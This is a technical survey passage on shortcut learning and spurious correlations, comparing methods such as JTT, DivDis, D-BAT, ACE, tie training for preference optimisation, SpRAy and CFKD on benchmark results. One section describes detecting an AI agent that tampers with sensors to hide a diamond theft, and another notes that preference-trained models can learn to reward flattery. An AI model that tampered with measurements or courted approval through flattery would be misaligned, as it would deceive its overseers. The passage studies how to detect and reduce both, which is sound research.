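The best evidence for ShortcutProbe comes from CelebA, since its validation set has no such balance. Accuracy on blond men rose from 44.8% to 88.3%. This seems to come partly from the model predicting "blond" more often overall, because accuracy on women who weren't blond fell from 96.2% to 82.4%, and average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.1%. But accuracy on blond women rose less, from 85.3% to 98.4%, so the gap between blond women and blond men shrank from about 40 points to 10.

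JTT did much worse here than in its original paper, especially on CelebA, where it reached 49.8% instead of 81.1%. Alavi used far weaker weight decay than the original and, on Waterbirds, trained the first network for one pass instead of 60 because the full schedule took too much compute. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the methods with standard settings, but not of the best they can do. Standard settings are probably more relevant when the shortcut is unknown, since a developer can't tune for groups that nobody has identified.

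### When there are no minority examples to find

If bird type and background are perfectly correlated, relying on the background causes no errors from which a method could infer the affected groups. Any remaining errors come from unusual birds or wrong labels.

The many-to-many version of Spawrious comes close to this situation. None of the held-out images showed a class in its test landscapes, and the ordinary network misclassified at most five held-out images per class. EIIL, SPARE, ShortcutProbe and JTT all scored lower than ordinary training on average, although the difference for ShortcutProbe was well within the variation between runs.

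When there are several shortcuts, the training data may contain no examples that contradict all of them at once, even if each one has plenty of exceptions. In Alavi's photographs of cats and dogs, the training data almost certainly had no images in which all four artificial shortcuts pointed to the wrong label. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 0.2%, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training.

One experiment seems to show that LfF can help even without exceptions in the training set. Nam and colleagues collected photographs of six activities and tried to train only on typical combinations of activity and place, such as climbing on a rock wall or fishing on water. LfF raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0% on a test set that showed the same activities in other places. Perhaps some of the training photographs showed very little of the place, so the biased network did poorly on them and the second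 network learned more about the activity. Real photographs vary in how clearly they show a spurious feature, and this can provide some evidence against a shortcut even when no label contradicts it. This evidence is unreliable, though, because the biased network can easily classify every climbing photograph if a rock wall fills the background of each one.

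## Using new data when no training example breaks the correlation

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, two of the four bird-background groups are empty. Reweighting can't help, because an empty group adds nothing to the loss at any weight. Error-based methods such as *Just Train Twice* fail too, because there are no minority examples for them to find.

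New data has to supply the missing evidence, but a second labelled training set isn't always necessary. Some methods use unlabelled inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used, plus a few labels. Another method, for language models, uses pairs of responses that a person judges equally good.

### Several rules that fit equally well

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call a dataset underspecified when several plausible rules describe it equally well, citing D'Amour and colleagues (2020) for the idea. They define the set of rules that remain possible as

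$$\mathcal F^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal F:\;L_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here 𝓕 contains every rule the network could learn, L_p(f) is the average loss of rule f on data from the training source p, and ε is a small number. When the correlation is complete, the set includes both the bird rule and the background rule, and no test set from the same source can distinguish them. Ordinary training returns one member of the set. Training several networks from different random starting points doesn't help much, because each has the same bias towards easy rules.

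HappyFaces, a benchmark from the company Aligned AI, is a simple example of underspecification. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD", but the unlabelled images include all four combinations. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, since a developer could intend either.

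The validation images show the four combinations equally often. Two copies of the text reader would therefore be right on every word and half the expressions, an average of 75%, so a method has to do better than that to show that it has learned both rules. The benchmark favours methods that need few mismatched images, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". The share of mismatched images in the unlabelled data is called the mix rate. For any two candidate rules C₁ and C₂, it is the probability that they disagree on an input from the target data, meaning data from the setting where the classifier will work:

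$$r=P_{\text{target}}\big(C_1(x)\neq C_2(x)\big)$$

### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several final layers, called heads. Every head learns to label the training data correctly, while a penalty pushes the heads towards different answers on unlabelled target data. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn to recognise the animal and another the ground, and the label of a single cow in a desert then shows which head to keep. The full objective is

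$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

L(fᵢ) is the loss of head i on the labelled data, and ŷᵢ is its prediction on a target image. The second term is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. The third term keeps each head's proportion of "cow" and "camel" predictions close to an expected proportion p(y), so that a head can't label every target image "cow".

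The penalty encourages independence rather than maximum disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another head on the target data would be using the same feature.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do ask for maximum disagreement. Their method, D-BAT, trains a first network in the ordinary way and then trains a second one to minimise

$$\frac1N\Big(\sum_{(x,y)}\ell(h_2(x),y)-\alpha\sum_{\tilde x}\ln\big[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big]\Big)$$

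The first sum is the second network's loss on the labelled data. In the second sum, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "waterbird" for a target image x̃, and the bracketed term is the probability that their answers differ. If the first network gives a mallard on a lawn a probability of 0.01, the penalty before weighting by α is 3.9 if the second network also gives 0.01 and 0.02 if it gives 0.99. Pagliardini and colleagues train the networks one after the other because they found that training both at once was unstable.

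One justification for training a second network to disagree with the first is an upper bound on the first network's error. The bound assumes that some rule is best on both the training and target data. The second network approximates the rule that fits the training data but differs most from the first network on the target data. If even that rule differs from the first network on only 30% of target images, the first network can be wrong on at most 30% of them. A developer could also average the two networks' predictions, which gives an uncertain answer wherever they disagree.

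Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, ask for disagreement on only part of the target data. For two classifiers, the target loss of their method, ACE, is

$$\frac1k\sum_{x\in A}\big[-\ln(1-p_1(x))-\ln p_2(x)\big]+\frac1k\sum_{x\in B}\big[-\ln p_1(x)-\ln(1-p_2(x))\big]$$

Set A contains the k target images most likely to get "landbird" from the first classifier and "waterbird" from the second, and set B contains the k most likely to get the reverse. By default, k is r̄/2 times the number of target images, where r̄ is a lower bound on the mix rate that the developer sets. The loss pushes both classifiers to become more confident in their answers on A and B, and leaves out the other target images. Training picks A and B again in every batch, so small initial differences between the classifiers can grow into separate rules.

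### How much disagreement each loss favours

Suppose half of the 1,000 target images show waterbirds and half have water backgrounds. The bird and background disagree on 100 of them, 50 with waterbirds on land and 50 with landbirds on water. The correct pair of classifiers, one for the bird and one for the background, would disagree on exactly those 100. The table shows the number of disagreements that minimizes each method's disagreement term, assuming that the DivDis heads keep the labels balanced.

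| Method | Disagreements at the lowest loss | Images that at least one classifier must get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 500 | 400 |
| D-BAT | 1,000 | 900 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | At least 100 | 0 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | At least 500 | 400 |

For DivDis, two independent classifiers that each answer "waterbird" half the time disagree with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The correct pair has a mutual information of about 0.53 bits at a mix rate of 0.1, so DivDis can lower its penalty by making one classifier worse. More generally, if the two rules answer "waterbird" on shares a and b of the target data, the ideal rate is

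$$r^*=a(1-b)+(1-a)b$$

If two classifiers' predictions are statistically independent, they disagree on half the images whenever either classifier assigns half of them to each class, but on only 18% if both assign 10% to the same class. D-BAT's penalty reaches zero only when the classifiers disagree on every image, so it suits a mix rate of 1, where the shortcut and the intended feature conflict on every new image.

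Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair attains the lowest possible loss under DivDis only when the mix rate is r*, and under D-BAT only when it is 1. Under ACE, which assumes a separate lower bound for each way the rules can disagree, the correct pair does so at any mix rate for which those bounds hold. But other pairs may attain the same loss. For example, if the true mix rate is 0.5 and ACE's lower bound is 0.1, classifiers that differ on only 100 of the 500 mismatched images can also have zero loss. A low bound is more likely to hold but does less to make the classifiers separate fully.

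### Results at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested this on six datasets with complete correlations. One consisted of points in a plane, and two consisted of joined pictures. The other three were made by removing the minority examples from Waterbirds, CelebA and the sentence-pair task. The researchers used mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three random seeds for each configuration.

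The results mostly matched the theory. DivDis reached its highest accuracy at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT reached its highest at 1, and both did worse as the rate moved away from those values. ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 beat every other method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. ACE with a lower bound of 0.5 was the best method at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates. D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest that D-BAT needs one feature to be clearly easier to learn than the other, because otherwise its first network may mix the two.

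The researchers measured the average accuracy on both features, and used the test labels to decide which classifier to score on which feature. The results therefore show how well the methods learned a pair of rules, but not whether a developer would pick the right one afterwards.

The researchers also had to choose whether ACE would pool the two kinds of disagreement or keep them separate. In the CelebA version, at a mix rate of 0.5, one kind (dark-haired women) made up 49% of the target photographs and the other (blond men) only 1%. Requiring equal numbers of both would force ACE to treat many other people as blond men. The researchers therefore pooled the two kinds on the three less artificial datasets and kept them separate on the balanced ones. The opposite choice gave clearly worse results, so it helps a developer to know roughly how the disagreements divide between the two kinds.

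They also ran the methods on the original Waterbirds training set, which does contain minority examples. The worst-group column is for the bird classifier, and the figures after ± show variation between runs.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
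| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |

ACE with the higher bound learned the background much better than DivDis did, but its lead in worst-group accuracy is well within the variation between runs. Ordinary training scored 74.1% on the worst group in Alavi's comparison, higher than any method scored here, so the size of these gains probably depends a lot on the training set-up.

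Daniels and colleagues suggest setting the lower bound without target labels by trying many values and watching the loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled data. If the bound exceeds the true rate, ACE has to make the classifiers disagree on images where the correct rules agree, and the loss should rise. This worked very well on the synthetic pictures and moderately well on the photographs. However, they used the true mix rates and test results to choose the cut-off for an acceptable rise, so the same cut-off may not work on new data.

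### Detecting tampered measurements

The same researchers applied ACE to language models that judge whether measurements are genuine. Suppose several sensors report whether a diamond is still in a vault. In trusted data the sensors are always accurate, so the diamond's presence is completely correlated with all the sensors reporting it. In untrusted data, an AI agent may have tampered with the sensors to hide a theft. The core feature is whether the diamond is actually there, and the spurious feature is what the sensors report.

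Daniels and colleagues used two existing datasets for this problem, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, with language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. They treated the untrusted data as unlabelled and measured how well each method ranked real successes above faked ones, averaging over eight random seeds. An alternative to ACE based on detecting evidence of tampering did best on both datasets, with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.961. ACE came within 0.01 of it on Diamond in a Vault, and clearly beat DivDis and the two simple baselines on Generated Stories.

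The competing method learns from cases where the individual measurements contradict each other, which happens when tampering partly fails. ACE doesn't use those contradictions, so it might still work against an agent whose tampering never produces them. But ACE had other helpful information in this test. Its lower bound of 0.1 was close to the actual rate of faked successes, about 10%, and the researchers built in the fact that the agent never tampers when the real outcome is good.

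### The CoinRun claim

A program that acts in an environment can also learn a shortcut. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right end during training, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When the coin is elsewhere, a program that learned to go right will still play competently but pursue the wrong goal. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

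Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, claim that ACE solves this problem. They trained a player on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward. From the recorded images, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person could then look at one image for each candidate and say which showed the intended goal. The player then trained for 100,000 more steps in the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

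| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

According to the abstract, the player "uses no new reward information in the new environment". That is true of the 65.42% result, but the 71.70% result depends on a person's one-bit choice. Even with that choice, the player missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so "solving" seems too strong.

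The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the ordinary player got no further training in the new levels. Some of the improvement could come from that extra practice, though Armstrong and colleagues show the ACE player turning back for a coin that the ordinary player ignored. They tested only one game. They also work with or for Aligned AI, the company that owns the algorithm, which was unpublished at the time. The 2025 paper gives ACE's loss for classifiers, but the company partly funded that work too.

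### How many labels it takes to choose

When two classifiers disagree about a mallard on a lawn, one correct label is enough to choose between them. To find such images, DivDis ranks the target data by how much its heads disagree, and a person labels the top few. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels but report that one was sometimes enough. In tests where the shortcut was completely correlated with the label, DivDis with 4 target labels did better than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128.

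Labels on random images are less useful, since at a mix rate of 0.1 there is a 19% chance that 16 random images include no disputed ones. A person can also choose a head without labelling any target images, by looking at which part of each training picture each head relies on. As with masks, this fails when the shortcut is a tint that covers the bird.

With k candidate rules and two possible labels, each labeled image can at best rule out half the candidates, so identifying one rule takes at least log₂ k labels, or five for 20 rules. It could take as many as k − 1 if each disputed image separates only one rule from the others. Choosing between imperfect classifiers takes more labels. If the better of two classifiers is right on 90% of disputed images, one label identifies it 90% of the time, while a majority of three independent labels does so 97% of the time.

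These counts assume a short list of candidate rules, but many more rules fit the data. When two features always agree in training, four rules fit perfectly: the bird rule, the background rule, one that predicts "waterbird" only when both features indicate it, and one that predicts "waterbird" when either does. Distinguishing all four takes two labels, one for a waterbird on land and one for a landbird on water. In general, m such features have 2ᵐ − 2 mismatched combinations, and each needs its own label because a rule could classify it either way. That takes 14 labels for four features and 1,022 for ten. A single label is enough only if training has already narrowed the candidates to two.

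### Whether the assumptions hold

All three methods need target inputs before deployment, including some on which the rules disagree. This assumption is reasonable for a hospital that plans to buy a classifier, because it can collect its own X-rays first. It is less reasonable when mismatches are rare, since a sample of 1,000 images will probably contain none if only one in 10,000 is mismatched. The methods also cannot expose reliance on the photographer's signature if it accompanies every waterbird in the target data too. A developer without suitable target data might instead generate counterfactual images for a teacher to judge, or remove a concept from the network during fine-tuning.

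The intended rule must also be among the ones the network learns. With two heads and three correlated features, a network could learn the background and the signature but miss the bird. A developer who used the labels to choose a head would then be choosing between two bad rules. The developer could notice this by measuring the chosen classifier's accuracy on a separate random sample, but that requires more labels than choosing a head does.

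Disagreement doesn't guarantee that a classifier has learned another meaningful feature. If the target photographs come from a new camera, a classifier could follow the background rule on the old camera's photographs and predict the opposite on the new camera's. It would fit all the training labels and disagree with the background rule on every target image without using the bird. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers may learn to disagree because of unrelated features.

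Finally, someone must be able to judge the disputed cases. The target inputs alone aren't enough to determine which rule is intended, just as training data alone isn't enough to identify the shortcut. Anyone who knows birds can label a mallard on a lawn without having thought about backgrounds, which takes much less knowledge than identifying the shortcut. A disputed X-ray may need a radiologist or a further test. In the tampering problem, a person who sees only the sensor readings couldn't settle the dispute.

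### Tie training for language models

Developers often train language models on preferences. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely. If the preferred responses also tend to be longer or more flattering, the model may learn to favour length or flattery. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes tie training, which adds pairs that are equal in quality but differ in such features.

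They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on preferences. In their simplified linear model, the loss on a pair is

$$\ell=-\ln\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,\tilde\theta^{\top}\Delta\phi,\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Δφ is the difference in features between the preferred response and the other one, θ̃ is how far training has moved the model's weights from their starting values, and β is a setting. The margin m is the model's preference for the winner. While margins are small, training settles approximately where

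$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is the average of its outer product with itself. A spurious feature can get weight either because preferred responses have more of it on average, which affects μ, or because its differences correlate with differences in quality, which affects Σ. Since μ and Σ are properties of the data source, collecting more pairs from it makes their estimates more accurate but doesn't remove the spurious feature's weight.

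In a tie, the quality features don't differ, so m depends only on the spurious weights. The method labels one response as the winner at random. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(m)+\ln\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest at m = 0, when the model has no preference between the two. Suppose the model prefers the longer of two equally good responses with a margin of 2. If the random label agrees, training increases the margin with a force of only 0.12, because the model was already fairly sure. If the label disagrees, training reduces the margin with a force of 0.88. On average, the preference for length shrinks, and the effect fades as the preference approaches zero. Nobody has to know that length was the problem, as long as some of the ties differ in length.

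This also works in principle when the correlation is complete. In the toy case with a core feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size 3, every ordinary example points along (1, 3). A tie would point along (0, 3), providing evidence that the spurious feature doesn't matter.

Moya and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining spurious weight for a simple case in which all spurious features vary equally and independently. If α is the share of ordinary pairs, λ₀ the variation of the spurious features in those pairs and σ² their variation in the ties, the weight falls to at most

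$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of its former size. With 25% ties that vary five times as much as the ordinary pairs, this is 37.5%. Ties that vary no more than the ordinary pairs give a limit of only 75%, so it helps to choose pairs that differ a lot.

In one test, the language model Llama-3.2-1B learned to recommend the better of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as the building's age and lobby size were correlated with the right answer only in training.

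| Training data | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

A small neural network on synthetic data gave a similar result. With 25% ties, its accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70%, whereas adding more ordinary data had made no difference.

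These experiments show that ties can remove the influence of spurious features, but they don't test whether ties work when the shortcut is unknown. The researchers built the hotel ties by choosing pairs of nearly equal quality that differed as much as possible in the known spurious features. They describe building ties systematically at scale as an open problem. A developer could let annotators mark two responses as equally good, and a varied collection of such pairs would probably differ in many features nobody had thought of. Further experiments would be needed to show whether the pairs differ enough in the features that matter.

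A tie can also do harm by increasing a model's overall reliance on spurious features, as *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose the model gives length a weight of 2 and flattery a weight of 1, and a tie compares a longer response with a more flattering one. The model prefers the longer one, so training on the tie lowers the weight on length and raises the weight on flattery. If flattery varies much more than length in ordinary responses, the total influence of the two features increases.

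They therefore select the ties on which the trained model has the strongest preference, which doesn't require knowing the spurious features. On a version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where the number of emojis was the spurious feature, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The candidate ties again came from editing known features, which made them reliable. With ties from annotators, a strong preference might mean that one response is better and the annotator missed it, so this selection could favour mistaken ties.

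So tie training depends on how well someone can judge quality. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method, imagined a quick judgement and a more careful one that share some errors. The person who replied agreed that ties based on the careful judgement would reduce the influence of features that fool only the quick one, but said they couldn't make the model better than the careful judgement. If flattery also fools the careful judge, the judge won't mark a flattering response as tied with a plain one of the same quality, and the model can go on rewarding flattery.

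## Finding the shortcut in a trained model in order to remove it

Most of the standard remedies can be used once someone has identified the shortcut. A developer could therefore train a network in the ordinary way, find a feature it relies on, judge whether that feature is spurious, and, if it is, apply one of those remedies.

Software can find many of the features a trained network uses by measuring which changes to an image alter the network's answer. A network trained on Waterbirds may respond to both beaks and lakes, but nothing inside it shows that the lake is the wrong one to use. The impossibility result of Lin and colleagues still applies, because a network trained only on a dataset adds no information about the task that the dataset lacked. Someone who knows what a waterbird is, or another model that learned it elsewhere, has to judge which features are shortcuts.

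### Heatmaps and clusters of heatmaps

An attribution map, or heatmap, gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the network's answer. Delzer and Bender describe a common way to compute one, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. If z_ij is what neuron i contributes to neuron j in the next layer, neuron i gets the relevance

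$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8, and two neurons contribute 6 and 2 to it. These contributions are the neurons' relevances. Each neuron's relevance is then divided among the neurons that feed into it, and this repeats down to the pixels, with the total staying at 8 in every layer.

A heatmap shows which part of an image the network relied on, but not which feature of that part. If it highlights a lake, the network may be using the lake's colour, its ripples or the straight line of the shore. Each heatmap also covers only one image, and a shortcut such as a watermark appears only in the heatmaps of images that contain it, so a developer might have to look through hundreds before noticing a pattern.

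Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the heatmaps automatically. It first measures the similarity of every pair of heatmaps h_i and h_j:

$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The setting σ determines how close two heatmaps must be to count as similar. The similarities form a matrix S, often with every entry set to zero except those between a heatmap and its nearest neighbours. SpRAy then computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where D is a diagonal matrix of the row totals of S. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues have nearly the same value for closely linked heatmaps, so they give each image a few coordinates in which similar heatmaps lie close together.

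In a well-known case, a network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. A cluster of heatmaps concentrated on that corner would be easy to spot, but a person still has to look at each cluster and decide whether it reflects a valid way to recognise a horse. If it doesn't, cluster membership can serve as a label for the spurious feature in methods such as Group DRO.

### Whether people notice a shortcut that nobody has named

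Stories like the one about the horses come from people who found the shortcut, so they don't show how often others miss one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using shortcuts they had planted. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

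They first checked that the networks used the signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that a network had not assigned to the chosen class, added the signal, and measured what percentage switched to that class. If more than 85% switched, they classed the network as relying on the signal. Networks for which less than 10% switched with every signal served as the normal comparison group.

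The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps; concept activation, which measures how sensitive a network's answer is to a concept the user specifies; and a ranking of the training images that most influenced an answer. When the researchers knew the signal and tested for it directly, heatmaps and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes but did less well with the blur. Heatmaps also raised false alarms, suggesting that normal networks depended on a signal they didn't use.

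To simulate an unknown signal, they compared explanations for the two kinds of network on images without the signal. If the explanations look alike, a developer has no reason to suspect the faulty network. None of the methods conclusively revealed the problem under this test. However, the test is stricter than many real situations, because a developer whose held-out X-rays come from the same hospitals would also have tagged images to examine.

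In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, saw a dog classifier's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. None of the explanations was effective for the group that wasn't warned. In the warned group, only concept activation helped, and only when the signal was visible. Concept activation requires the user to name the concept first, so a developer can use it only to check for a shortcut they already suspect.

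Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by separating what an explanation contains from what people can see in it. They criticise the earlier study's measures as hard to interpret. For example, on the measure for unknown signals, where a lower score is better, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 and ideal heatmaps 0.991. They instead train a second classifier to predict from an explanation whether the network it explains relies on the shortcut. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that didn't, and set aside 30 of each for testing.

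| Accuracy on networks set aside for testing | Small square | Stripe | Noise over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| From heatmaps | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| From influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| From extracted concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the explanations contain information about the shortcut, often in a form that people can't perceive. But the second classifier learned from 70 networks known to rely on that shortcut. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't train such networks, so this result doesn't yet offer a way to find an unknown shortcut.

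Another proposal is to detect when a network starts to learn a shortcut, without identifying the shortcut. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones and put a white patch in the corner of every even digit. They tracked how much information the model's internal representation kept about the image. This amount rose at first, then fell sharply as the model began to use the patch, because the patch alone was enough for the task. When only some of the even digits had the patch, the fall was much smaller. The method estimates the information for idealised, infinitely wide networks. The researchers also interpreted the curves by comparing them with curves from training on data without the shortcut, and a developer may not have such data.

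### Correction with labels from SpRAy

If SpRAy can recover the group labels, methods that need those labels can be used even when the shortcut is unknown. Delzer and Bender tested this by running each method twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

They deliberately made the task hard. Except for one medical dataset, which they used unchanged, each dataset had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric versions, it matched the label in 98% of one class and was evenly split in the other. Each minority group therefore had 8 training images and 2 validation images.

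Each image in the simplest dataset, Squares, shows a small square whose brightness is the core feature, on a background whose brightness is the spurious one. Two datasets use CelebA photographs. In one, the label is smiling and the shortcut is a watermark's opacity, and in the other, the label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with or without cancer, in which the colour cast reveals the hospital. The dataset used without changes, Follicles, has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, whose size is correlated with their stage of growth but isn't a valid way to determine it.

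Ordinary training produced networks with high validation accuracy. On symmetric Camelyon17, for example, accuracy was 99.0% on the validation images but 55.3% on test images with equal-sized groups. The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies. Where there are two figures, the first is with true group labels and the second with labels from SpRAy. A single figure for a method that needs group labels means that SpRAy gave no usable ones. CFKD doesn't use group labels. Projection removes the shortcut's direction from the network's activations, and the sensitivity penalty discourages the network from responding along that direction.

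| | Ordinary training | CFKD | Sensitivity penalty | Projection | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
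| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. On those five, using SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones lowered each method's average by about 1 to 4 points. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the images in two dimensions, tried many settings, and drew the clusters by hand. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have repeated the result.

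The labels were nearly perfect on Squares but much less accurate elsewhere. In the symmetric watermark data, SpRAy put 30 images in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 6 belonged there. When gender was the shortcut, the clusters often followed background colour instead. On Camelyon17, a black bar across a few images stood out more than the colour cast.

Those last two results count as failures because SpRAy found something other than the benchmark's designated shortcut. The background colour may have been a second, accidental shortcut that the network used, as the researchers suggest, but they had no labels to check this. A developer with no designated shortcut would face the same uncertainty about every cluster.

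Some of the differences in the table are noise. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet the sensitivity penalty scored 7 points higher with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. The likely cause is the choice of settings, which relied on two validation images per minority group. Suppose a poor model has a 30% chance of classifying each minority image correctly. It then has a 9% chance of getting both of a group's validation images right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets both right.

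DFR was also at a disadvantage. It retrained the last layer on 32 images in every dataset except Follicles, and in most cases the network had already memorised them, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network misclassified some of them, DFR came second with true labels.

### Edited pictures that a teacher judges

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) relies on a teacher who knows the task. For each image, a generative model finds a small, realistic change that makes the trained network switch its answer, and the teacher labels the edited image. For example, the network might label a mallard on a lake as a waterbird but switch to "landbird" when the lake is changed to a meadow. If the teacher still sees a waterbird, the network relied on the background, and the edited image is added to the training set with the label "waterbird".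 If the edit turned the mallard into a sparrow, the network was right to change its answer, and the image is discarded.

The teacher only has to recognise a waterbird, not name a shortcut or know that one exists. The edits also create minority examples, so the method can work even when the training data contain none. Delzer and Bender cite earlier work in which it worked without any.

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine rows and the second highest in two more. It was the only method that clearly helped when gender was the shortcut. But the teacher in these experiments was another network rather than a person, and it had been trained for the same task on data in which all four groups were equally large. It therefore contained the information that the other methods lacked, so the comparison shows the benefit of a reliable teacher more than the merit of the algorithm.

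The researchers generated four edits for every training and validation image, so a human teacher would have to judge 4,000 edits for a dataset of 1,000 images. Labelling the background of each original image would take a quarter as many judgements, but only someone who already suspected that the background was the shortcut would know to label it.

The method failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers couldn't find out why. The edited images looked plausible to them, but only a pathologist could judge whether a patch of altered tissue still shows cancer.

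### Captions and error slices

Because words are easier to judge than heatmaps, several methods describe a network's mistakes in language, using models that have learned to connect images with text. *Domino*, from 2022, searches for error slices, which are sets of examples that have something in common and on which the network does unusually badly. It groups held-out images by their content, their labels and the network's predictions, then finds phrases that match each group.

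*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2024) starts from captions instead. A captioning model describes the images that the network misclassified, and the method extracts keywords and scores each one by

$$\text{score}(w)=\text{sim}(w,\text{misclassified})-\text{sim}(w,\text{correct})$$

Here sim is the average CLIP similarity between the word and the images of one class. If "forest" matches the misclassified waterbirds much better than the correctly classified ones, the model may be using the forest as a shortcut.

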